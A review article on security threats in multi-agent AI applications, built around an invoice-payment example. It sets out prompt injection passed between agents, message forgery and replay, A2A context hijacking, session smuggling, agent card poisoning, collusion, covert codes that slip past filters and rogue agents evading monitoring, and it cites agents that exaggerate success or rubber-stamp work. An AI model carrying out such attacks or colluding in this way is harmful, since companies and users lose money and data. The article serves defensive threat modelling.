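# Security threats specific to multi-agent AI applications

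## What a multi-agent application is and when a threat is specific to it

A multi-agent application is software in which several agents divide a job among themselves. A large language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that uses such a model to choose the next step and then acts through tools, which are pieces of ordinary software the program may call. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read files, browse the web, edit stored data and coordinate with other agents over long stretches of work. According to *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), developers now deploy groups of agents in fields including financial trading, medical consultation and software development.

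Multi-agent applications face the threats that any single agent faces, as well as some new ones. An attacker who misleads one agent may also reach the others, because agents pass on what they have read, store it in shared files, and give each other tasks along with the permissions to carry them out. But a successful attack on a multi-agent application might have worked just as well on a single agent. Identifying which threats are specific to multi-agent applications therefore requires some definitions and then a test.

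### The parts of the system

Many multi-agent applications have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a travel request. The orchestrator splits the request into a flight search and a hotel booking, sends each part to an agent with access to the right database, and combines the answers. It sees only the text those agents return, not the instructions inside the flight agent, which may belong to another company.

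A communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which, and its shape is called the topology. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) compares three common topologies. In a star, all messages pass through the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent receives the output of the agent before it. In a mesh, agents write to one another directly and no agent has overall control.

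Agents can also affect each other without sending a message, through shared state. This is anything that one agent writes and another later reads, such as memory, files, plans and summaries. A false statement in a shared file can mislead an agent that starts work days later. Finally, in delegation, one agent gives another a task and some authority to carry it out, such as permission to spend up to a certain sum.

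Prompt injection is the attack that recurs most often in this field. An attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an opened document all as text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from material to work on. A web page or an e-mail can therefore redirect the agent that opens it. Jing and colleagues point out that in a system with several agents, other agents may also forward a message, summarise it or store it. Planted text that has been passed on this way looks like a report from another part of the same system rather than text from a stranger.

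### An invoice system

A company might pay its suppliers through four agents. The mail reader opens the invoice mailbox and can send replies. The policy checker looks up purchase orders and spending limits but cannot change them. The payment agent holds the credentials for the company's bank account and can make transfers. The coordinator, which is the orchestrator in this example, has no outside tools; it assigns work and passes on results.

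The communication graph is a star with the coordinator in the middle. The coordinator has one channel to and one channel from each of the other three agents, and there are no other channels. For a typical invoice, the mail reader sends the coordinator a short summary (supplier, order number, amount, bank account). The coordinator passes it to the policy checker, which returns a verdict, and then sends a payment order to the payment agent. The payment agent has one rule, which is to transfer money only if the order includes an approval from the policy checker. All four agents also read and write a shared case file, where each records what it has found or done.

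Text from outside can get from the mailbox to the payment agent, even though the tools are distributed so that no single agent both reads strangers' mail and moves money. The text can travel through the coordinator's messages or through the case file, and no arrow in the communication graph would show the case file route.

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) built a similar but larger system for their experiments in *HARP*. It has seven specialist agents, and a transfer request must go through policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks before a fixed rule approves or rejects it.

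### What counts as a separate participant

*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge" that reviews 197 works, gives the most careful account of when a threat is truly multi-agent. Its basic unit is the principal, a separately addressable participant whose outputs can affect the others. A system must have at least two principals to count as multi-agent, regardless of how many language models it contains.

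Suppose the company adds a second policy checker for large invoices, and both checkers are copies of one model with identical instructions. They are still two principals, because each has its own history, the coordinator can send an invoice to only one of them, and planted text can reach one without reaching the other. An attacker who controls one checker can also use it to mislead the other. None of this would be possible if they were a single participant.

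Treating the copies as independent judges would be a mistake, though. Yang and colleagues note that shared models, prompts or sources of evidence can make principals err in the same way. A forged invoice that fools one checker may well fool both.

Under this definition, two models can also make up one principal. If the payment agent drafts each order with one model and has a second model criticise the draft, the pair is one principal as long as no other agent can address the critic. Errors inside the pair may be serious, but they are errors of a single agent.

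### Four roles that interaction can play

Yang and colleagues count something as a security failure only if it violates a stated property. An invoice system is insecure if it breaks a rule its owner has set, for instance that one supplier's mail never reaches another supplier, or that money goes only to accounts the company has verified. Becoming slower or less accurate does not in itself make the system insecure. Interaction between principals can relate to such a failure in four ways.

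The failure may be *inherited*. An invoice contains planted instructions, and the mail reader follows them and replies to the sender with a copy of a competitor's quotation. A mail-reading agent working without the other three would have done the same, because the attack requires only a mailbox and a reply tool.

If the planted text instead includes a request for everything the mail reader can find, including the contents of the case file, the reply may contain the spending limits that the policy checker looked up and the account details that the payment agent recorded, none of which were ever in the mailbox. A leak was possible without the other agents, but their shared file exposes more data, so the effect is *interaction-amplified*. Interaction can increase an attack's likelihood, reach, persistence, privilege or impact.

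A *composition-induced* failure occurs only when parts that are harmless on their own are combined. For example, an outsider learns the number and amount of a genuine purchase order and sends an invoice that quotes both correctly but names the outsider's own bank account. The invoice contains no planted instructions. The mail reader summarises it correctly, and the policy checker approves it because the order number and amount match. The coordinator combines the summary and the approval into a payment order, and the payment agent, whose rule requires only an approval, sends the money. The outsider gets paid because no agent checked the account, even though every agent followed its instructions.

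*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a help-desk agent escalates a request to a billing agent and passes along a contaminated summary from its memory. An evaluator who examines one agent alone finds only routine tickets at the help desk or routine refunds in billing.

In the *structural* case, the violated property concerns a relation between principals. Suppose that invoices above a certain sum need independent approvals from two policy checkers. An attacker compromises both checkers and has them coordinate their verdicts. The system still produces two approvals, but they are no longer independent. A single agent could not have violated this rule, because independence requires at least two agents. Structural threats include collusion and the manipulation of a quorum, the minimum number of votes that a decision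 requires.

### Cutting a link and running the attack again

One successful attack on the full system cannot show that an effect is amplified, because amplification is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The tester needs two sets of trials to support that claim. The tester first defines the property being tested and the event that counts as violating it, then runs the attack many times on the intact system and records the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attack reaches its goal. For the second set, the tester removes one link, keeps the agents, tools, tasks and attack the same, and repeats the trials.

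Here *p* is the attack's success rate with the link and *p₀* is its success rate without it. If *p₀* is about equal to *p*, the failure is inherited as far as that link is concerned. If *p₀* is lower but still above zero, the link amplified the failure. If the attack works with the link and never without it, the failure is composition-induced. If *p₀* is higher than *p*, the link was protecting the system.

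In the invoice system, cutting the channel from the mail reader to the coordinator does not stop the competitor's quotation from leaving the company. If the mail reader loses access to the case file, the wider leak is still possible but is limited to the contents of the mailbox. The success rate might not reflect this reduction at all, since the mail reader may send just as many improper replies as before, so the tester has to record what the replies contain.

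Cutting the channel from the policy checker to the coordinator prevents the misdirected payment, because the payment agent never receives an approval. It also prevents payments to honest suppliers. Any attack that ends in a payment would look composition-induced under this test, because the system can no longer make payments. A fair comparison must therefore also report how well the system does its ordinary job after the cut.

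Li and colleagues use two interventions to test how far a system's work depends on a channel. Deleting the channel measures how far the work depends on the channel being there. Masking keeps the channel but replaces its messages with fillers that suit the sender's role and carry no information, which measures how far the work depends on what the channel carries. They measure accuracy on ordinary tasks, not attack success, but a tester could repeat an attack under the same two conditions. Pairing attacked runs with clean ones that start from the same database state, as Rahman and colleagues do, is also useful. It shows what the attack changed, but a tester still has to remove the channel to see what the interaction changed.

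When an attack is suspected to depend on a combination of parts, testing each part alone is the more informative control. Arif and colleagues put a trigger phrase in the user's request and a tampered instruction template inside one of the agents that received pieces of the request. They ran the system with neither part, with the phrase alone, with the template alone and with both, 50 times per configuration. After they optimised the placement of the parts and the routing between agents, the attack with both parts succeeded in an average of 60 to 65% of runs across three topologies, depending on the model. It did not succeed when both parts were absent.

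Yang and colleagues cite this experiment as one that directly isolates the compositional effect. That description is fair for the trigger phrase, which did little alone, but less fair for the template. In one setting with Mistral-7B, the template alone triggered the behaviour in half the runs, and adding the phrase raised that to all of them, which looks more like amplification. The experiment also used a simulated system and counted a run as a success if a marker word appeared in the compromised agent's output. Its figures are therefore evidence of how the mechanism works, but not of the damage it might do.

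A tester can also remove every link at once by giving the whole job to one agent, though few published evaluations include this comparison. Hagag and colleagues did so with harmful requests from a malicious user and with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, behind every agent. The results went in all directions:

| Environment | Arrangement | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, 100 tasks | One agent | 10% |
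| | Orchestrator and one executor, which returns control after each action | 3% |
| | Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% |
| Desktop, 44 tasks | One agent | 4.5% |
| | Orchestrator and two specialists | 4.5% |

In the browser tasks, refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% with one agent to 40% with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator splitting the request into small browser actions, so that no specialist saw enough of it to recognise the harm. The unchanged result on the desktop is weak evidence of an inherited effect, since 4.5% of 44 tasks is two tasks. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement.

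The comparison cannot identify which link is responsible, because moving from one agent to three changes each agent's tools, its instructions and the paths between agents all at once. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one such feature at a time where possible, and otherwise reporting which ones changed together.

This procedure does not work for collusion between the two policy checkers, because removing one checker leaves no pair of approvals whose independence could fail. The violation rate drops to zero by definition, whatever the attack was. Yang and colleagues therefore call for comparisons that keep the relation between the agents but vary it. In the invoice system, the tester would keep both checkers and the two-approval rule, and compare compromised checkers with honest ones, or two copies of one model with two different models. If honest copies approve the same forged invoices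 as often as compromised copies do, the shared model is enough to explain the double approvals, so they are not evidence of a secret agreement.

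## The multi-agent threat categories in the OWASP guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its rankings of web-application risks, publishes several lists of threats to agents, which testers can use to decide which attacks to try. The most detailed is *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025). Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists threats numbered from T1 (memory poisoning) to T17 (supply chain compromise). A companion document, *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (23 April 2025), applies the threat list to systems of several agents.

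OWASP expects most of these threats in single agents too, and warns that having several agents makes them worse. Most of the list is therefore inherited or interaction-amplified, in the terms of the previous section. Readers find the relevant threats by answering six questions about their system. The sixth is whether the system relies on several interacting agents, and those who answer yes are directed to T12, T13 and T14. T16 also concerns interaction but is listed under the question about tools, so a team that reads only the multi-agent part will miss it.

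### From a list to a whole system

The guide uses MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) for threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong in a system and what to do about it. The method comes from Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025). It divides a system into layers, and the analyst looks for threats in each. *02 - Threat Taxonomy*, a page of an unofficial online playbook derived from the guide, lists seven layers: foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and agent ecosystem.

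For the invoice system, an analyst would examine in turn the models behind the four agents, the case file, the software that carries the agents' messages, the servers, the logs, the payment credentials with their spending rules, and the dealings with suppliers and the bank. This analysis includes the case file, which the communication graph leaves out.

The playbook's *10 - Case Studies* takes three worked examples from the guide: an expense reimbursement process, the agent framework ElizaOS, and MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data. The examples describe plausible threats to such systems, not actual incidents. In the playbook's version, the expense system has only one agent, with document retrieval, tools and a human reviewer, so an analyst can learn little from it about messages between agents.

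In the expense example in OWASP's threat list, an attacker exploits a misconfigured channel between agents to produce fake reconciliation reports that hide unauthorised withdrawals. In another scenario, a compromised human-resources agent grants fraudulent salary increases, which trigger payments through the payroll system. OWASP does not specify whether this agent can both change salaries and start payments by itself. If it can, one compromised agent is enough, and the failure is inherited from single-agent systems rather than specific to multi-agent ones.

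### The four multi-agent entries

In agent communication poisoning (T12), an attacker attacks the channels between agents to spread false information, disrupt work or influence decisions. In some of OWASP's scenarios, the attacker forges messages that report a consensus, or alters or delays messages in transit. In others, the attacker only has to introduce a false statement, which the agents then pass on in their ordinary messages.

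OWASP's first defence is cryptographic message authentication, which lets the receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody changed it. This stops forgeries but not a false statement that a mail-reading agent copies from an invoice, because the agent really did send that message. For critical decisions, OWASP also recommends a consensus of several agents, which helps little if they are copies of one model and share its errors.

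T13, rogue agents in multi-agent systems, covers malicious or compromised agents that escape normal monitoring and take unauthorised actions or leak data. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a rogue agent poses as the agent that approves payments. In another, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several low-privilege agents, collecting partial approvals so that it never reaches manual verification. In a third, a compromised agent's outputs contain malicious logic that other agents absorb and pass on, which OWASP calls an "infectious backdoor".

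Defenders can counter T13 by limiting what agents may do, constantly monitoring their behaviour, and isolating any rogue agent they detect, together with its memory and message history. They should also watch for blocked agents that return under a new identity. OWASP acknowledges that no cryptographic method yet exists to attest a language model's integrity, so defenders have to rely on controlled hosting, regular attack exercises, and monitoring of inputs and outputs instead.

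In human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), a person exploits the way agents delegate to, trust and depend on one another. An attacker might send a request back and forth between two agents until one grants it, assuming the other has already checked it. OWASP also describes a fraudster who persuades agents one by one to approve an identity that a check by the whole system would reject. The misdirected payment in the previous section worked in much the same way. An outsider quoted a genuine order number but a different bank account, without compromising any agent or forging any message.

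OWASP recommends restricting delegation, authenticating agents to each other, monitoring their behaviour and dividing tasks so that an attacker cannot carry privileges from one agent to the next. None of these measures would have stopped the misdirected payment. The company needed an agent or a fixed rule to check the account against its own records.

The fourth entry, insecure inter-agent protocol abuse (T16), covers flaws in MCP and in A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that agents use to find each other and exchange tasks. A malicious agent might exploit missing checks in an A2A exchange to approve deleting data without user consent. An attacker might also tamper with an MCP server's response so that the receiving agent treats planted text as trusted context, or put a misleading tool description in a shared registry. OWASP recommends strong authentication, encryption, validation of everything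 received through the protocol, and delegation limited to narrowly defined functions. It also recommends signing agent cards, the machine-readable descriptions of an A2A agent's identity and skills.

These entries overlap because OWASP defines each by a different feature: a channel for T12, the condition of an agent for T13, a human attacker for T14 and a protocol for T16. Flooding a system with tasks appears under T14 when a person does it, under T13 when rogue agents do it, and again under T4 (resource overload) because it exhausts computing capacity. OWASP gives no success rates or frequencies for any of these scenarios, so the list doesn't show which threat a team should address first.

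### The Top 10 and the clash of numbers

OWASP announced a shorter list, the Top 10 for agentic applications, at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025). Three entries directly concern interaction between agents. Microsoft summarises ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, as the spoofing, interception or manipulation of messages where authentication or integrity checks are weak. ASI08, cascading failures, covers a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. ASI10, rogue agents, covers agents that drift from their purpose or fall under an attacker's control and then do harm beyond their intended scope.

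A comparison of the definitions gives this mapping:

| Top 10 entry | Closest entries in the threat list | Difference in scope |
|---|---|---|
| ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | T12, T16 and part of T9 (identity spoofing) | T12 also includes false content sent over a sound channel |
| ASI08, cascading failures | T5 (cascading hallucination attacks), parts of T4 and T12 | ASI08 describes an effect with any cause; T5 concerns false information |
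| ASI10, rogue agents | T13 and part of T7 (misaligned and deceptive behaviours) | ASI10 includes drift without an attacker; T13 requires a malicious or compromised agent |

No Top 10 entry corresponds directly to T14. Its scenarios about gaining access fit best under identity and privilege abuse, while its flooding scenario could end in a cascading failure. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also mentions collusion and self-replication in its description of ASI10. T13's scenarios of coordinated flooding and the infectious backdoor are close to these.

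The same T number can refer to different threats in different sources. According to the playbook's *02 - Threat Taxonomy*, the core list had fifteen entries in April 2025, and that taxonomy uses T16 to T47 for an extended set of threats. Version 1.1 of the threat list later assigned T16 to protocol abuse and T17 to supply chain compromise. According to *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, an article from the consultancy Elevate, the guide uses T16 for model inconsistency and T17 for semantic drift.

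The two derived sources disagree about where the extended numbers come from. Elevate attributes them to the guide, whereas the playbook describes them as "project-local identifiers" outside the official taxonomy. Either way, "T16" in a security report can refer to two unrelated threats, and readers need both the threat's name and the list's version to tell which one is meant. The documentation for OWASP's AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, contains another set of agent risks. One appendix maps them to the Top 10, and another covers the MAESTRO layers.

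OWASP may still revise the categories of December 2025. Its resource pages list *Securing Agentic Applications V2* with a date in November 2026, but as of early October 2026 it has not been published.

### One invoice under several categories

Suppose an attacker sends the company an invoice with instructions planted in the attachment. The mail reader follows them and records in the case file that the supplier has a new bank account and that the policy checker has approved the payment. It reports the same to the coordinator. The coordinator issues a payment order, and the payment agent, which checks only for an approval, transfers the money.

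| Step | Threat entry | Relevant control from OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| The mail reader obeys the attachment | T6 (goal manipulation) | Check the agent's behaviour against its original goal |
| It writes a false approval into the case file | T1 (memory poisoning), T13 | Record the source of every memory update |
| It reports the approval to the coordinator | T12, T13 | Validate messages as well as authenticating them |
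| The payment agent relies on the false approval | T14 | Restrict delegation and authenticate agents to each other |
| Later invoices use the false account | T5, ASI08 | Verify stored information before relying on it |

The attack involves T16 only if a protocol flaw contributes to it, for example by letting the mail reader fill in an approval field that only the policy checker should set.

A team that filed the incident under T12 alone might respond by having agents sign all messages, but the same kind of attack would still succeed because the mail reader would sign its false report too. Fixing the fourth step would be more effective. If the payment agent accepted only approvals signed by the policy checker, a compromised mail reader could not produce one. It could still deceive the policy checker about the bank account, so the company would also have to check the account against its records.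 An incident report is therefore more useful if it lists the steps in order, each with its own category, than if it gives the whole incident one label. Yang and colleagues also describe attacks as paths.

The category can even depend on whether a person or an agent acts last. In one of OWASP's scenarios, planted text makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the transfer. OWASP files this under T15, human manipulation. If a payment agent made the transfer instead, the same attack would fall under the multi-agent entries.

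### Proposed extensions

In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed seventeen additional classes of threat. They judged that OWASP did not cover ten of them and only partly covered the other seven. They described each class, explained how it arises and gave an example, but reported no experiments measuring how often it happens.

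The proposals mix attacks with faults that need no attacker. Yang and colleagues' criterion, that a security failure must violate a stated property, helps to separate them. By that standard six of the seventeen are clearly security threats:

- In *unsafe delegation escalation*, an agent gains privileges through badly designed inheritance. A verifier, whose job is to check other agents' work, starts executing tasks itself.
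- *Heterogeneous multi-agent exploits* divide a forbidden task among agents that each appear compliant when viewed alone.
- *Multi-agent backdoors* are hidden functions in a model's weights that let agents built on the same model coordinate in secret.
- *Emergent covert coordination* occurs when agents develop a shared code, for example one that a content filter does not recognise.
- *Emergent insider threats* arise when agents with conflicting objectives attack one another, such as by manipulating a verifier into ignoring its safety rules.
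- *AI supply chain social engineering* targets the people who maintain open-source software, with disinformation or AI-generated messages.

The last of these is a serious threat, but an attacker could use it just as well against software with one agent or none. The case for heterogeneous exploits is stronger. Hagag and colleagues' browser tests with GPT-4o support it, although in those tests the orchestrator divided the task, so the attacker did not have to.

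Five other classes can be security failures or quality failures, depending on the system's rules. A planner may force a task through over a verifier's objections (*delegation pressure*), or an executor's confident language may persuade the verifier (*affective framing*). A verifier may accept everything to keep the team's success rate high (*emergent collusion*), and an executor may exaggerate its success to avoid having its work undone (*trust misuse between legitimate agents*). If the invoice company requires the policy checker's approval for every payment, a coordinator that overrides a refusal has broken a security rule, even without an attacker, but overriding a checker that only comments on the wording of e-mails may only produce a worse e-mail.

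The fifth, *context distortion*, is a side effect of a defence: a security filter rewrites a message and loses a detail. In Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's example, a database may then return wrong or sensitive information. A wrong answer is a quality failure, but disclosing data to a recipient who had no right to it is a security failure.

The remaining six are mainly quality failures: incoherent planning, outputs tailored to an evaluation metric, flawed evaluation methods, confusion between several agents' messages, gradual changes to a task as agents pass it on, and false statements that other agents accept. All of them can make a system less useful without violating any access or payment rule, but attackers can also exploit some of them. For example, agents that accept a supplier's account number that another agent invented by mistake could also accept one planted by an outsider.

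Version 1.1 of OWASP's threat list addresses two of the gaps that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt report. They write that the guidance does not address role inheritance and treats hallucinations as isolated events, but the entry on privilege compromise (T3) names dynamic role inheritance, and T5 describes false information that grows as agents exchange it. Covert coordination remains a gap because OWASP's measures against rogue agents depend largely on noticing when an agent departs from its role, and two agents that exchange signals inside ordinary-looking work may not appear to do so.

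## Forged, altered and poisoned messages between agents

OWASP's entry on agent communication poisoning (T12) covers forged messages, messages altered in transit, and false statements that honest agents pass on. Each needs a different defence, as following one message through the invoice system shows.

Suppose the policy checker approves invoice 118, for €4,200 to a supplier's account. It sends the approval to the coordinator, which includes it in a payment order to the payment agent. Five things can go wrong:

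- *False sender.* An attacker or another agent writes an approval in the policy checker's name.
- *Altered content.* The approval is genuine, but someone changes the account number before it reaches the payment agent.
- *Replay.* An attacker copies the genuine approval and sends it again a week later, so the company pays twice.
- *Changed route.* An attacker who controls where messages go holds back a refusal, or sends a large invoice to a checker that only knows the limits for small ones. Yang and colleagues point out that routing can change a system's security even when the content of the messages stays the same.
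- *Poisoned content from a genuine sender.* In the misdirected payment described earlier, every message came from the agent it appeared to come from and arrived unaltered, but the account number was the outsider's.

An attacker needs access to a channel or control of an agent to carry out the first four attacks, but can carry out the last by sending the company an e-mail.

### How an A2A exchange works

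Agents inside one program can pass messages directly, but agents that belong to different organisations need a common protocol such as A2A. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, analysed version 1.0.0 of the specification and divided an exchange into six stages. Suppose the coordinator asks an outside agent to confirm that a new supplier is a registered company:

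1. *Discovery.* The coordinator fetches the outside agent's card, which lists its identity, skills, network address and login requirements.
2. *Authentication.* The coordinator logs in by the method given on the card, such as an API key.
3. *Initiation.* The coordinator sends its request. The outside agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has an identifier and a status.
4. *Execution.* The outside agent works on the task and sends updates.
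5. *Interruption.* If the outside agent needs more information or a new login, it pauses the task and asks. Work resumes when the coordinator replies. This can happen any number of times.
6. *Termination.* The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

Several tasks can belong to one context, an identifier under which the outside agent keeps the history of a conversation.

A2A sends credentials with the connection, so each agent can authenticate only the agent that contacted it, not the origin of the message. If the outside agent passes the request to a subcontractor, the subcontractor cannot verify that it originally came from the invoice company. The invoice system would have the same problem internally if its four agents used A2A. Every message passes through the coordinator, so the payment agent would authenticate the coordinator but have no proof that the policy checker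 had approved anything.

An agent may sign its card, but A2A does not require this. A signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent has the skills it lists.

Lotfi and colleagues also searched for attacks that work even when every party follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to convert the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, look for gaps in the map, and check each gap against the original text. Of the 16 candidates that passed, the researchers confirmed 11 by hand, rejected four and found one was a duplicate.

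In one confirmed attack, a client that knows the identifier of another client's context sends a new task in that context. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. The agent therefore answers using the other client's history, which may include approvals and business data. The intruder's messages also remain in the history and can distort later answers to the rightful client. The intruder logs in under its own name, so it doesn't need to forge a sender. Developers can close this gap in the specification for their own agents by rejecting messages from anyone but the context's owner.

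### Rewriting the messages to one agent

An attacker who can change messages in transit may not have to compromise any agent. He, Lin and colleagues tested an attack they call Agent-in-the-Middle (*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, 2025). The attacker can read and change the messages sent to one victim agent, but has no access to the other agents, their tools or the channels between them. The attacker knows the system's task, but not which models it uses or how its agents are connected. The attacker uses a separate language model to read the intercepted messages, judge how well its earlier instructions worked, and write new ones to suit the victim's role.

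The researchers built their test systems in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and ran every agent on GPT-4o. They used four topologies: a chain of three agents, a tree with two parents and two children each, a mesh of three agents, and four agents with random connections. In some trials, the attacker tried to make the system refuse its task. In others, the attacker tried to make it produce a specific harmful output, which was a wrong answer letter for multiple-choice questions and, for programming tasks, an extra function that scans the names of the user's files.

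Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3% across the two frameworks. The AutoGen results for biology questions and for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, show the pattern:

| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Mesh | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Extra function, HumanEval | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
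| Refusal, HumanEval | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

Wrong answers were harder to get through when agents could discuss them. The extra function was easier to get through, probably because it doesn't interfere with the rest of the program, as He and colleagues suggest.

The mesh appeared resilient partly because of which agent was attacked. When the attacker targeted the third agent to speak instead of the second, the success rate for wrong biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. The main results also use the most persuasive of three styles of instruction. With the least persuasive style, the same attack on the second agent succeeded in only 13.6% of cases.

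He and colleagues also attacked two existing software-development systems. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain with no monitoring step, the attack planted the extra function in at least 75.7% of cases, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it worked in 45 to 69% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer. He and colleagues attribute the two complete failures to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase of work. They inferred this from the system's design and did not test it by removing the restriction.

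The study assumes that the attacker already has access to the channel, and it tests no defences. If the victim accepted only messages with a valid signature from a known agent, this attacker could no longer change what the victim reads.

### Instructions smuggled into a session

Signatures are less useful when the victim has chosen to contact the malicious agent. Unit 42 (2025), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A client agent sends an ordinary request to a remote agent. Before returning the expected answer, the remote agent sends further questions or instructions, and the client agent acts on them. A2A's interruption stage gives the remote agent an ordinary reason to send such messages. The user typically sees only the final answer.

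Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news. In the first, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge. The second attack requires knowing about the buying tool, which is the kind of information the first attack extracted.

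The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not observed the attack outside its own tests. It also doesn't consider the attack a flaw in A2A, since any protocol that keeps conversation history could be vulnerable. A malicious agent can adjust its approach after every reply, whereas an attacker who plants text in a document has to write it in advance. Interaction therefore amplifies a prompt injection by giving the attacker more attempts and more information.

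### Results by protocol stage

In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks across three phases of an A2A system's operation: admission, when the system chooses which agents to work with; orchestration, when it manages their tasks; and execution, when agents fetch files and return results. They adapted the A2A project's official sample programs to travel, healthcare and finance. Each system had a host agent as orchestrator and three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filter for harmful inputs and outputs, between the user and the system.

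| Phase | Attack | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Imitations of a genuine agent card | 82–83% | Not reported |
| Admission | Agent with undeclared functions | 100% | Not reported |
| Orchestration | Many tasks left waiting for input | 100% | 85–91% |
| Orchestration | Tasks that depend on each other in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
| Execution | File address that points to internal data | 100% | 23–48% |
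| Execution | Script hidden in a returned document | 100% | 91–94% |

The ranges cover the three domains. The figures for imitated cards are averages over several models.

In both execution attacks, the host forwards harmful content that it did not write. In one, a user can give the host the address of a file inside a remote agent's private network, and the host passes the address to the remote agent, which opens the file. In the other, a malicious agent can return a document containing a script, which the host passes to the user's browser. Li, Chu and colleagues recommend instructing the host to reject internal addresses and remove scripts, so that it protects the remote agent and the user as well as itself.

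The criteria for success explain some of the 100% figures. The attack with undeclared functions counts as successful if the system fails to notice the malicious agent, and the script attack counts as successful once a marked document reaches the client agent, even if no browser runs the script. The effect on harmless tasks is more informative. In the healthcare system, the score on these tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595 with one malicious agent that had undeclared functions.

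Sample programs also tend to have fewer safeguards than commercial products, so the rates may not carry over. However, *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) reports that another benchmark, AIP-Bench, examined commercial platforms and demonstrated a multi-stage attack that hijacks a payment.

### Posing as another agent

An attacker can impersonate an agent without breaking any cryptography if the receiver identifies senders by what is written in the text. Suppose the coordinator's software joins the other agents' reports into one text, with the sender's name before each. A compromised mail reader could end its report with a line that looks like a verdict from the policy checker, and the coordinator's model would read that line as a separate report.

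Language models are also poor at recognising a genuine agent by its card, and attackers can place imitations in open directories. In the A2ASecBench test, a model had to pick the genuine card out of a set that also contained ten imitations, and it failed in about 82% of cases on average. Random guessing would fail in 91%, so the text of the cards helped the models only slightly. A signature would help, but only if the client already knew which key belonged to the genuine agent.

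A card's text can also contain an attack. Host agents read cards to decide which agent should get which task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a malicious remote agent puts instructions in its card's description, and the host's model follows them. Signing the card would not prevent this, because the malicious agent would sign its own text. Unit 42 warns that an agent can become malicious later by updating its card, so checking the card once is not enough either.

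A receiver is safer if it never takes a sender's name, role or approval status from the body of a message. Ordinary software can verify the sender's key, attach the name, and keep it separate from the text the language model reads.

### What signatures cannot verify

A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. Encryption, by contrast, keeps outsiders from reading the message.

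Suppose the policy checker signs its approvals, and ordinary software verifies the signature before the payment agent can transfer money. Nobody else, including a compromised coordinator, can then forge an approval. The coordinator has to forward each approval word for word, because a summary would not match the signature.

If the policy checker signs only the word "approved", an attacker can attach the signature to any order, so the signed text should include the invoice number, the amount, the account and the intended recipient. It should also include a unique number and an expiry date so that the software can reject a replay. A signature cannot stop an attacker from withholding a refusal, but the payment agent still will not pay if it requires explicit approval.

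These checks also need to be mandatory. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) tested ACP, another protocol for messages between agents, and found that configurations that did not enforce strict checks allowed altered data and leaks.

The poisoned invoice from the previous section can get through even with all of these defenses. The mail reader's false report carries a valid signature, and so does the policy checker's approval, which includes the attacker's account. The signatures do not stop the payment, though they may later help investigators find the agent that introduced the account.

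A check on content, such as the comparison with the company's own records, would stop it, provided that the mail reader cannot edit those records. If the supplier is new or claims to have changed banks, the records are not enough, and an employee has to call the supplier on a number obtained independently of the invoice. Unit 42 similarly recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the language model cannot influence.

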